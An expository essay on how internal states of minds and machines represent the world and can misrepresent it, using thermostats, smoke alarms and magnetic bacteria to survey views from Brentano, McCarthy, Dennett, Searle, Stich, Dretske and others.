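# When a machine's internal states represent the world, and how they can be wrong

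## What it means for an internal state to be about something

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief about today's weather has it, and so does a memory of last year's holiday, but a pebble does not. Words, pictures and signposts also have intentionality, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that they seem to get it from the people who make and use them. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. They have mostly studied intentionality in human minds, but some machines have internal states that may have it too. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature of the room, and a robot vacuum cleaner stores something very like a floor plan. Philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists disagree about whether such states represent anything and, if they do, what, partly because they do not all mean the same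 thing by "representation".

### Brentano's observation

The modern discussion starts with the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874) that all mental phenomena, and only mental phenomena, point towards an object. The remark that troubles philosophers most is in a 1911 appendix, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes at length. Brentano wrote there that one house can be larger than another only if both exist, but when someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist, and the object of the thought "need not exist at all". A person can admire Sherlock Holmes, who never existed, and the admiration is still about someone, just as admiration for Albert Einstein is.

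Absent things raise a milder version of the same puzzle. A thought about a mountain in Tibet is a state of a brain that may be thousands of kilometres away, and it is not obvious what makes that state about the mountain.

The philosopher Tim Crane, in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that the best-known phrase in Brentano's 1874 book, "intentional inexistence", meant existence *in* the mental act. Brentano applied it to every object of thought, real or fictional, because he believed that science deals only with appearances. The problem of missing objects arose for him only after he gave up that view and allowed thoughts to be about real things outside the mind. Crane therefore thinks it is a mistake to read the 1911 remark back into the 1874 book, as many writers do because the phrase sounds as if it concerned things that do not exist.

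The word "intentionality" goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the image behind it is of a mind aimed at a target, like a bow. An intention to buy milk is an intentional state, but so are the belief that the shop is open and the fear of the dog outside it. Saying that a machine's internal state has intentionality therefore does not imply that the machine means to do anything.

### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

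*Mental Representation* (2025), by the philosopher Manolo Martínez, gives the example of a person who walks into a room where a hidden red bulb is shining on a white wall, and sees the wall as red. Some physical state inside the person, presumably a pattern of activity in the visual parts of the brain, is the vehicle of the representation. Its content is what would have to be true for the representation to be correct, namely that the wall is red. Since the wall is white, this is a misrepresentation, meaning that the vehicle is present but its content is false.

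Vehicle and content have different properties. The pattern of brain activity is not red, and a printed sentence could carry much the same content in ink. Inspecting the vehicle neuron by neuron would not show whether it is correct, because that depends on the wall. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, counts this among the most puzzling things about representation. Correctness depends on facts outside the organism that seem to make no difference to how the brain processes the state, yet people routinely cite it to explain behaviour. Suppose a man misses his train because he believes that it is not yet eight o'clock. If he is wrong by fifteen minutes, that explains why he reaches the platform nearly fifteen minutes after the train has left.

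Being about something that does not exist is different from misrepresenting something. Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, give the example of the belief that Elvis is dead, which is true even though Elvis no longer exists. They also point out that a desire for a martini that confers eternal life is about a drink that does not exist, but the desire goes unfulfilled rather than misrepresenting anything.

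### Two questions

A theory of representation has to explain why some states represent when most do not, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls the representational-status question. It also has to answer the content-determination question of why a state that represents has one content and not another. Martínez illustrates both questions with "place cells", brain cells that become active when an animal is in a particular spot. On status, many scientists treat the firing of these cells as a representation, but hardly anyone would say the same of the cells' colour. On content, those scientists take the firing to represent places and not days of the week.

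Shea doesn't separate the two questions because he thinks nobody understands representational content without answering both. Still, people can agree that a state represents something and disagree about what it represents. For example, a frog has an internal state that triggers a flick of the tongue when a fly goes past. Philosophers who agree that this state represents something disagree about whether it represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing.

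The choice among these proposals determines what counts as a mistake. A frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has made an error on the first two proposals but not on the third. The philosopher Frances Egan argues more generally in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that a state can be said to have occurred incorrectly only if something determines the condition under which it is correct. Many philosophers go further and treat the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representing. On their view, a state that could not be wrong would not be a representation.

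Egan is a realist about vehicles, but she disagrees with rival theories about content. She holds that the facts about a mechanism and its surroundings do not fix a single content, and that the choice of content depends partly on the interests of whoever is explaining the mechanism. Someone explaining the frog's place in its pond will say that its internal state represents a fly, while someone explaining how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Martínez objects to theories that leave such choices to scientists, because they explain what a state represents for the scientists, when the aim was to explain what it represents for the system that contains it. Egan accepts that content is an explanatory gloss. She thinks the underlying computational theory can explain the frog's successes and failures without mentioning content, and that the rival theories have so far failed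 to single out one content.

### Why correlation is not enough

Most attempts at a theory begin with correlation. In Shea's definition, the fact that one item *a* is in state F carries correlational information about another item *b* being in state G just in case

P(G*b* | F*a*) ≠ P(G*b*)

The fact that *a* is F carries correlational information about whether *b* is G if the probability that *b* is G, given that *a* is F, differs from the probability that *b* is G when nothing is known about *a*. For example, the number of rings in a tree trunk carries correlational information about the tree's age. This relation requires no mind or purpose, so it appeals to people who hope to explain aboutness in terms of something less mysterious.

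To see what goes wrong, suppose that of a hundred walls, ten are red, two are white but lit by a hidden red bulb, and eighty-eight are white in ordinary light. Let R be the visual state that occurs in front of the ten red walls and the two white walls lit by the red bulb.

| Condition of the wall | Probability | Probability given R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| White, under a red bulb | 0.02 | 0.17 |
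| White, in ordinary light | 0.88 | 0 |
| Red, or white under a red bulb | 0.12 | 1 |

R carries correlational information about every condition in the table, since the two numbers differ in each row. The numbers don't show that R is mistaken at the two trick walls. The 0.83 measures how often R and red walls go together, and it stays the same when R occurs in front of a white one. Taking the strongest correlation as the content would select the bottom row, which counts R as correct all twelve times, even at the trick walls. Philosophers call this failure to allow for error the disjunction problem. Shea adds that a brain state usually correlates most strongly with other brain states nearby, and that an animal may sensibly rely on a weak correlation with the presence of a predator.

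A stricter notion of information cannot explain error either. The philosopher Fred Dretske said that a state "indicates" a condition only if the condition holds and the state makes it certain, given suitable background conditions. On this definition, when R occurs in front of a trick wall, it fails to indicate a red wall rather than indicating one falsely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske recognized this problem and proposed that a representation is a state with the *function* of indicating something, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it.

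Another repair is to count only what happens under normal conditions. In ordinary light, only red walls produce R, so R means red. Dennis Stampe suggested something like this in 1977 under the name "fidelity conditions", and Martínez explains the idea with tree rings, whose number matches the tree's age as long as no severe drought or fire has interfered. But the theory still has to explain why ordinary light is the condition that counts. R correlates with red walls in some rooms and just as well with white walls in others, so something besides correlation has to determine which rooms count. If that is an onlooker's judgement, the theory has assumed the aboutness it was supposed to explain.

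Shea still includes correlation in his account. An animal that cannot observe a condition directly can act on something that correlates with it, provided the correlation holds for a reason that carries over to new cases. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and someone who has learned this starts avoiding leaves of the same shade. If that shade in leaves happens to correlate with a plant poison, the person is right to avoid them, but only by luck.

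### Three senses of "representation"

Much of the argument over whether a brain or a machine "has representations" comes from people using the word in stronger and weaker senses. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort these senses into three levels in *Use and usability*.

At Level 1, a representation is any internal state that carries information about something. A person's heart rate represents how excited the person is, and the activity in the middle layers of an artificial neural network represents the network's input. This usage is common in machine learning. It is also very permissive, because it counts causes and effects as representations of each other.

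Level 2 adds that the information must be useful to the system and in a usable format. For a rat looking for food in a maze, information about the location of the food is useful, and information about the texture of the walls generally is not. Useful information can still be in a format that is hard to use. The signals that leave the eye contain enough information to identify the object in view, but the brain has to process them further before a simple readout could recover the object's identity. Researchers often test for a usable format with a linear decoder, a small program that tries to recover the property of interest from a weighted sum of the measured activities.

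At Level 3 the system must use the state. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person or a monkey judging which way a field of dots is drifting. Many parts of the nervous system carry information about that direction. Experimenters changed monkeys' judgements by intervening on one visual area, MT, which is a large part of the case that MT represents motion. If an area carries the same information but interfering with it changes nothing the animal does, it represents direction at Level 2 but not Level 3.

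Baker and colleagues think the levels suit different kinds of research, and they do not rank them. They informally polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference. Some researchers said they thought about representation in a stronger sense than the one they used in their publications, and none said they thought about it in a weaker one.

The levels differ in what they let us say about error, which Baker and colleagues illustrate with prism glasses. The glasses flip the image that enters the eyes, so a person wearing them for the first time may reach left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the wearer's visual system misrepresents where the object is. Suppose that without the glasses, an object on the right produces visual state A and an object on the left produces state B. The glasses reverse this pairing. In both conditions the object's position determines which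 state occurs, and an observer who knew whether the glasses were on could always work out the position from the state. The statistical dependence is as strong with the glasses as without them, so Level 1 gives no basis for tracing the wearer's mistake to a misrepresentation.

Level 3 describes this case better. With the glasses on, the object on the right produces B, and the arm goes left, as it always has in response to B. Baker and colleagues call this misuse, meaning that the information is present and usable but the wearer's reaching does not fit it. If the arm learned with practice to go right in response to B, the error would be gone, even though B would carry the same information as on the first attempt.

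Level 2 also allows for error, but defines it relative to a task. If R's task is to pick out red walls, R fails at that task when it occurs in front of a trick wall. But a researcher has to assume what the task is, and Baker and colleagues concede that Level 2 offers no way to settle a disagreement about it. Evidence that a system uses a state also doesn't establish by itself what the state represents. A stroke might disrupt a frog's hunting without representing anything, whereas stimulating the right neurons might make the frog snap as though a worm were there. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to show that changing the state changes behaviour in the way one would expect from its supposed content.

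A state could pass all of these tests without being a belief. According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, a belief typically also responds to evidence, guides action together with desires and serves as a premise in reasoning. Someone who finds the hidden bulb will probably still see the wall as red, but will stop believing that it is. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Eric Schwitzgebel defends the rival view that to believe something is to have the right pattern of dispositions, whatever representations lie behind them.

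## The thermostat and the question of whether it has beliefs

An older kind of household thermostat contains a thin strip of two metals, for example brass and steel, bonded face to face. Brass shrinks more than steel as it cools, so when the room gets colder, the brass side pulls the strip into a curve. Once the strip curves far enough, its end touches a metal contact and closes an electrical circuit, which lights the furnace. As the room warms, the strip bends back, the circuit opens and the furnace goes out. Turning the dial moves the contact, so the strip has to bend more or less to touch it.

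Suppose someone has set the dial to 20 degrees. The circuit closes at 19 degrees and opens at 21, so that the furnace doesn't keep switching on and off. Between those temperatures the circuit stays as it was, so at 20 degrees the furnace may be on or off, depending on whether the room last reached 19 or 21.

Now someone puts a lamp on the shelf below the thermostat, and its heat keeps the strip at 23 degrees while the room is at 17. The strip has the shape it would have in a 23-degree room, so the circuit stays open, the heating stays off and the people in the room get cold. No part has broken, and the strip's shape matches its own temperature exactly. Still, we would naturally say that the thermostat has the room's temperature wrong by six degrees, and also that it thinks the room is too hot. The first remark treats the strip as representing something, while the second makes the bigger claim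 that the thermostat believes something.

### McCarthy's three beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) defended the claim that a simple thermostat has beliefs. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. On this account, a thermostat warmed by a lamp can falsely believe that the room is too hot. McCarthy did not ascribe to it any beliefs about the weather, the battle of Waterloo or even whether the heat is on.

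McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He wrote *B(s, p)* for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. Anyone can make up such an assignment of beliefs to states, even a silly one, so he also needed a standard for judging whole assignments. He wrote *β(W, M, B)* for the claim that *B* is a good notion of belief for machine *M* in world *W*. A good notion ascribes the beliefs we would expect *M* to have, whether or not they are true, so the thermostat can have a false belief when the lamp is on.

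McCarthy deliberately kept his criteria for a good assignment of beliefs rather vague. The beliefs should include the more obvious consequences of other beliefs, be as consistent as possible and change in a reasonable way as observations come in. The machine should generally do what it believes will achieve its goals. It should believe what it asserts, unless lying serves one of those goals. If two assignments explain the behaviour equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better. This rules out beliefs for stones, because nothing a stone does requires a belief to explain it. The thermostat meets the criteria, though partly because there is so little to test. It never has more than one of its three beliefs at a time, so they can't conflict, and it does no reasoning.

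A fault in McCarthy's own house shows how ascribing beliefs to a thermostat might help. It was too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. A valve had stuck and kept the hot water flowing, and neither thermostat was mistaken. McCarthy also imagined a thermostat whose wires to the furnace had been cut. He would still say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so could help the person who has to fix it. Here are both faults alongside the lamp example, with the dial at 20 degrees and temperatures chosen for illustration.

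| Fault | Room | Ascribed belief | What has gone wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp near the thermostat | 17 degrees | Too hot | The belief is false |
| Cut wires | 17 degrees | Too cold | The belief is true, but no current reaches the furnace |
| Stuck valve | 25 degrees | Too hot | The belief is true, but the hot water keeps flowing |

The lamp and the stuck valve go with the same belief, but moving the lamp fixes one problem and the other needs a plumber.

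McCarthy conceded that nobody needs the concept of belief to understand a thermostat. His practical reasons for ascribing beliefs apply to computer programs. Users usually can't observe a program's current state, and programmers can sometimes diagnose a fault as a false belief before they look at the details. He chose the thermostat because a simple example makes it clearer what ascribing beliefs involves, and partly, he admitted, to provoke. He also noticed that thermostats can measure temperature in different ways while the three beliefs stay the same.

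McCarthy (1983), *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, compares the thermostat to the number one. We wouldn't need numbers if every set had exactly one member, but a number system still has to include one. A stone would correspond to zero. The paper also quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. This is the same error as in the lamp case, though the manufacturer presumably just wanted customers to put the control in the right place.

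### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already proposed in *Intentional Systems* (1971) that we can sometimes explain and predict what a system does by ascribing beliefs to it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes this method from two others. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics, such as the rates at which brass and steel expand. From the design stance, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will work as its designer intended, so we expect the heating to come on when the room is colder than the setting on the dial. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on them. For example, we would predict that a thermostat will leave the heating off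 if it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that the room is at 23.

Dennett holds that to be a believer in the full sense is just to be a system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great variety from the intentional stance.

An object does not qualify as a believer if treating it as one gives us no new predictive power. Dennett gives the example of the lectern he is speaking from. We could describe it as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wanting to stay there, and so correctly predict that it will stay put. But we already knew it would, and we chose the beliefs to fit.

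Dennett holds that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact. One objection is that whether something has beliefs can seem to depend on how much the observer knows. An engineer can predict a thermostat's behavior without mentioning beliefs, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that Martians with much better physics might predict ours in the same way, particle by particle. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will react in the same way to all of them. A Martian who followed only the particles would never see what those movements have in common.

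Dennett explains why the thermostat is still a weak case of belief. We might allow it half a dozen beliefs about the room and the boiler, but it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it believes that some A is too F and that doing K would help, where "too F" could mean too cold, too empty or too slow.

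Dennett borrows an analogy from McCarthy. A very short coded message may have two solutions that both make sense, but a long one almost never does. The simple thermostat is like a very short message, and Dennett adds to it. He gives it an eye to recognize shivering people and an ear to hear them say how cold it is. He teaches it some geography, so that it can conclude it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. He also gives it more tasks, including choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

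Each addition rules out some of the other interpretations. A water tank, for example, contains nothing that corresponds to the shivering people or to Winnipeg. Eventually only one interpretation is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. At that point Dennett is willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

The extra equipment would also help in the lamp case. The simple thermostat has nothing to check the strip against, but the enriched one could detect that the strip's reading of 23 degrees was wrong, because its eye would pick up people shivering and its ear would pick up their complaints.

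Dennett finds no "magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. He says we first find that the intentional stance works on a system and then try to interpret some of its internal states as representations, rather than starting with representations and working up to beliefs. On his view, those states are representations because of the part they play in regulating the system's behaviour.

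### Searle's objection that belief would be everywhere

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) quotes McCarthy's remark that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle thought that, taken literally, this would ruin any hope of artificial intelligence being a science of the mind, because such a science should explain how things with minds differ from things without them. If a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense that our children do, he thought, then so do telephones, adding machines and light switches. He asserted without argument that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that any theory that denies this is false. In his view, we talk as if thermostats perceive things because our tools extend our purposes, which makes it natural to attribute our intentionality to them metaphorically.

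Searle also listed what the hunk of metal would need to have real beliefs. The beliefs would need content, conditions under which they were satisfied, and what philosophers call a direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is for the world to match it. They would also have to be able to be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. I don't think anything in a metal strip could correspond to a nervous belief, or even a weak one. But if the strip represents the room as being at 23 degrees, it has content and a condition for being correct. So one can agree with Searle that the thermostat has no beliefs and still think the strip represents something, although Searle would regard that description as also metaphorical.

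McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, answered that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery. He argued that we should ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what someone knows about it. For example, we might tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking that the room is too hot, which makes good use of what the child already knows about minds. McCarthy (1986) added that children learn to ascribe beliefs and desires because doing so explains behaviour, and that they can do this without knowing anything about neurons.

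This handles the case of the light switch, but it makes belief depend on what somebody finds it helpful to say. Searle had insisted that the difference between the mental and the non-mental must lie in the systems themselves. Otherwise, he wrote, an observer could decide to treat hurricanes as mental.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett gives a better answer in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). Under his "unity condition", we can explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. An animal may look for food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single physical description covers just those episodes. But if a sea creature waves its tentacles whenever it meets a certain chemical, we need to mention only the chemical and the movement. The thermostat is like the sea creature, because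 its circuit closes whenever the strip cools past a certain point. So Bennett does not count the thermostat as having beliefs, though he accepts that the condition is a matter of degree.

McCarthy could reply that his three beliefs do unify something, since they apply to thermostats that work in quite different ways. But that is a similarity between devices, and Bennett is asking for variety in the behaviour of a single device. Dennett's enriched thermostat has that variety, because it can detect the cold through the strip, the eye or the ear, and can respond by lighting the boiler, ordering fuel or checking for draughts.

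### Stich's doubts about rationality

The philosopher Stephen Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, worried more about people than about thermostats. From the intentional stance, we predict what an ideally rational agent would do, and people are not ideally rational. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich supposes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, rather than that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. An ideally rational agent could not be bad at sums, so Stich argues that Dennett's version of belief leaves us unable to describe the boy. It would also make nonsense of psychologists' research on how people reason badly.

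The thermostat does not raise this problem. When the lamp is on, it starts from a false belief and does what a rational agent with that belief and goal would do. It has no reasoning that could go wrong, so the assumption of perfect rationality fits a thermostat better than it fits a person. This is awkward for the theory, which is mainly about people.

Dennett says in *True Believers* that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as circumstances require. He also accepts that when people contradict or deceive themselves, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. Stich prefers this defence to another he finds in Dennett's writings, that evolution has made us nearly rational. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that avoids everything resembling a food that once made it ill will have many false beliefs about what is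 poisonous, but it may still thrive.

But Stich doubts there is a clear ideal to revise downward from. He asks whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there, and he doesn't think we know what the question means. On his own account, we measure others against ourselves. When we say that someone believes the room is too hot, we mean that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely that it is. Familiar kinds of mistake are then easy to describe, because we make them too.

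Stich also doubts that we can ignore inner workings when deciding who has beliefs. Dennett had once imagined discovering that some people were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians, and had allowed that this would upset our views about who is a believer. Stich asks why it should, since the puppets would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as anyone else. If we would still refuse to call them believers, then our ordinary concept of belief must involve some claim about inner workings.

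Dennett does say in *True Believers* that his test severely constrains how a genuine believer is built, since nothing simple could behave in such varied ways. But the puppets remain a problem, because radio signals produce their varied behavior. A defender of Dennett could reply that the real believer is the Martian, or the Martian and the puppet together. However, we would have to open up the puppet to find that out, so the defender would be conceding a good deal to Stich.

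### Dretske's strip and O'Brien's objection

Fred Dretske used the thermostat in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) to ask the smaller question of whether its metal strip represents the temperature. He wanted a representation's meaning to help explain what it does. The fact that the strip's bending indicates the temperature therefore has to explain why the bending switches on the furnace, since the bending could do both without the two facts being connected.

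Dretske was willing to say that the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature, because it has the *function* of indicating it. The strip got this function from the manufacturer, who needed something to switch on a furnace when a room got cold and made the strip part of the switch because its bending indicates the temperature. An identical strip lying in a drawer bends the same way, but nobody has given it a function, so on this account it represents nothing.

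The function is also what makes the lamp case an error. The strip no longer indicates the temperature of the room, but that is still what it is for, and so it misrepresents the room as being at 23 degrees. (The strip does go on indicating its own temperature, and Dretske owes some reason for saying that its function concerns the room instead.)

The philosopher Gerard O'Brien objects that Dretske uses the wrong relation to explain how the thermostat controls the furnace. Changes in the room's temperature cause changes in the strip, and the strip's curvature also matches the temperature, with each change in one corresponding to a change in the other. In a real thermostat the causal relation produces the match, but O'Brien imagines each without the other. If the curvature matched the temperature without being caused by it, the furnace would still come on at the right times. If the room heated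 and cooled the strip but the strip kept its shape, the furnace would never come on. O'Brien concludes that the match explains the control, and that the thermostat therefore supports theories on which a state represents something by resembling it, as a map does.

I think the strip that keeps its shape is less of a problem for Dretske than it looks. Its curvature doesn't indicate anything. The warmth of the metal still indicates the temperature of the room, but no manufacturer has connected that warmth to the furnace. Dretske can therefore say that the bending was always the state with the function of indicating temperature.

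O'Brien's other case is more telling, because it shows that the furnace depends on the strip's shape, however the strip came to have it. But Dretske also wanted to explain why the strip is in the circuit, and a manufacturer could hardly have relied on a coincidence. The orderly match between shape and temperature also matters less if nobody touches the dial. A strip that snapped between two shapes, at 19 and 21 degrees, would run the furnace just as well. The rest of the range matters because the owner may want to set the dial to 16 or 22.

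Resemblance alone does not explain the lamp error either. With the lamp on, the strip's curvature still matches the strip's own temperature, and it would match the column of a mercury thermometer warmed by the same lamp, but it no longer matches the room's temperature. That is a mistake only if the curvature is *supposed* to match the room's temperature, and Dretske introduced functions to explain what a state is supposed to match. So even if O'Brien is right about how the strip controls the furnace, he seems to need something like Dretske's function to say when the strip is wrong.

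### What the thermostat lacks

McCarthy held that a simple thermostat has beliefs, but none about itself. It doesn't believe that it believes the room is too hot, and the system in his house didn't know that the valve was stuck. His household coped by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system could physically have done the same. McCarthy thought a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded, report its failures, and adapt to them. He also saw no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language.

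Dennett's simple thermostat has too few connections with the world for its states to be about heat in particular. It also lacks the many true beliefs from which, according to Dennett, false ones normally arise. Someone who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool still believes, correctly, that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. When the lamp is on, McCarthy's thermostat has one belief, and it is false. By Stich's test, the state would not count as that belief at all, because it supports none of the inferences we would draw, such as that opening a window would help.

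Searle argued that putting a computer inside a robot, with a camera to see and limbs to move, adds no understanding. He would presumably say the same about adding an eye and an ear to a thermostat.

Dretske and O'Brien set weaker requirements for representation, and both count the thermostat's strip as a representation. On Dretske's account, the strip gets its function from its manufacturer, whereas an animal's internal states can acquire theirs through evolution or learning. On O'Brien's account, the strip resembles what it represents only in a single quantity that rises and falls. It has no separate parts whose arrangement could match the layout of a room.

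## What a smoke alarm's signal is about

The strip in a thermostat responds to temperature, which is also what the thermostat's owner cares about. The owner of a smoke alarm cares about fires, but the alarm responds to small particles in the air, and fires are only one source of them.

*Smoke Alarms* (Lee and Pineda, 2010), written for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, describes the two main kinds of sensor in household alarms. An ionisation alarm contains a tiny amount of radioactive americium and two electrically charged plates. The americium knocks electrons off atoms in the air, and the electrons and charged atoms drift to opposite plates, producing a small, steady current. When smoke enters, its particles attach to the charged atoms and neutralise them. The current falls, and the circuit sounds the horn. A photoelectric alarm contains a beam of light and a light sensor outside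 the beam. Smoke particles scatter some of the light onto the sensor, which generates a current, and the horn sounds.

Both sensors respond to particles whether or not they come from a fire. Particles from a toaster or a hot pan also neutralise charged atoms and scatter light, and droplets of oil and water scatter light especially well. Lee and Pineda summarise a 1995 survey of a Native American community in which 77 per cent of respondents blamed cooking for their frequent nuisance alarms, and bathroom steam accounted for 18 per cent of such alarms.

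Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024), in *Performance of New Smoke Alarms and Aerosol Measurements*, tested alarms in a mock kitchen at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They ran 120 tests covering ten kinds of ordinary cooking, half of them with the extractor hood on. The food came out well done, but none of it caught fire. With the hood off, the alarms sounded in these shares of the tests:

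| Type of alarm | Dark toast | Fried bacon | Grilled cheese sandwich | All ten kinds of cooking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older, ionisation | 100% | 92% | 0% | 43% |
| Older, photoelectric | 0% | 75% | 0% | 12% |
| Older, both sensors | 58% | 67% | 0% | 21% |
| New models | 50% | 83% | 0% | 31% |

With the hood on, no type of alarm sounded in more than 12 per cent of tests overall. Since 2015, the American standard for smoke alarms has included a test with broiling hamburgers. The new models had all passed it, but Mensch and colleagues did not find them clearly better than the older ones. The alarms hung about two metres from the cooktop, so these rates are probably higher than in most homes. Still, Lee and Pineda cite a study of Alaskan villages in which 92 per cent of homes with ionisation alarms had nuisance alarms, compared with 11 per cent of homes with photoelectric ones.

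### Fire, particles, or "fire or toast"

Suppose dark toast sets off a smoke alarm and nothing is on fire. We could call the signal a false report of fire, a true report of particles in the chamber, or a true report of "fire or toast". Lee and Pineda write that cooking particles can be "mistaken" for smoke from a fire, but also that a nuisance alarm is usually "a true indication of the present state of the sensor".

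The simplest theory that might settle the matter is what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes R. On this theory, the signal means that there is a fire only if nothing but a fire ever causes it. Toast has just caused it, so the signal must mean something like "fire or toast", and the alarm was right. If steam sets it off tomorrow, the signal will turn out to have meant "fire, toast or steam". The theory therefore can't count any signal as a mistake, because whatever causes the signal is included in what it means.

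This is the disjunction problem in the form that Fodor made famous in the 1980s. The philosopher Robert Cummins sums it up in *Covariance II* by saying that misrepresentation "is always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content". Requiring the signal's cause to be *reliable* does not rule out toast because, as Cummins points out, we can make almost any cause reliable by describing the situation in enough detail. Mensch and colleagues found, for example, that dark toast set off the older ionisation alarms in every test with the hood off.

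Fodor's 1987 version of the theory requires that all and only instances of a property cause the symbol for it. The word "only" leads to the disjunction problem, and "all" is a problem because some instances don't cause the symbol. A fire in a closed garage, for example, may burn for some time before the alarm in the hall sounds. Without "all", we have no reason to say that the signal means "fire" rather than "fire whose smoke has reached the hall". To keep it, we have to say that any fire would set off the alarm given a fair chance, and then explain what a fair chance is. Cummins thinks this is especially hard to explain for a mind. A cat has a fair chance of causing a thought about cats only if the thinker is paying attention and knows what cats look like, and the theory was supposed to explain such knowledge.

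Restricting the theory to normal conditions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose conditions are normal when nobody is cooking or showering, so that only fires set off the alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports two objections Fodor raised against this kind of restriction. The signal might mean "fire while nobody is cooking", which fits those conditions just as well. Even if it means "fire" under those conditions, we need a reason to think it still means "fire" when someone makes toast.

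The disjunction problem also arises in machine learning. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) discuss evidence that large models of different kinds come to organise their inputs in similar ways. They argue that this similarity can't show what any internal state represents, because it doesn't determine which of the state's causes count as errors.

### Dretske's bacteria and the problem of distance

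In a house where nobody ever cooks or showers and only fires set off the alarm, "fire or toast" is no longer a serious rival to "fire". But the signal still has several causes. The fire fills the room with smoke, smoke particles enter the chamber, the current falls and the horn sounds. We need a reason to say the signal is about the fire rather than the particles or the current. Reliability favours the current, because a large enough fall in the current almost always sets off the alarm, while a fire may not.

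Perception raises the same problem. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents the chair, even though light from the chair and activity in the retina are more immediate causes of the perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the person represented the light or the retinal activity instead, they would not try to walk over and sit on the chair.

Fred Dretske held that the thermostat's strip represents temperature because its function is to indicate temperature. In 1986 he saw that appealing to functions doesn't solve this problem. His example was a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. According to Scientific American's *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria*, such bacteria swim along the sloping lines of the Earth's magnetic field, which lead them down towards the mud. Dretske's bacteria need the mud because it contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby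 can lead them up to the surface, where the oxygen kills them.

This looks like misrepresentation in a very simple organism, but whether it is depends on the function of the magnets. They indicate where there is little oxygen only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and natural selection favoured them for doing both. If their function is to indicate the direction of the field, they do it correctly even next to the bar magnet, so the bacterium dies without misrepresenting anything.

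Adding a second sensor would not make the alarm's signal definitely represent fire. Dretske considered bacteria that could also find the mud by its dim light, and noted that their internal state might then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Likewise, the signal of an alarm with both kinds of sensor might mean "the current has fallen or light has scattered". Dretske therefore required that a system be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. A person can recognise a fire by its crackling, a hot door handle or a neighbour's shout, and can always learn another sign, so no fixed list of nearby signs covers everything that might lead the person to think of fire. The alarm is built with one or two ways to detect fire and never gains another, so by this standard its signal does not definitely represent fire.

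The requirement seems too strict because it would rule out misrepresentation by any sense that an animal has from birth and cannot retrain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general requirement by 1988. He still held that content can explain behaviour only if it comes from learning.

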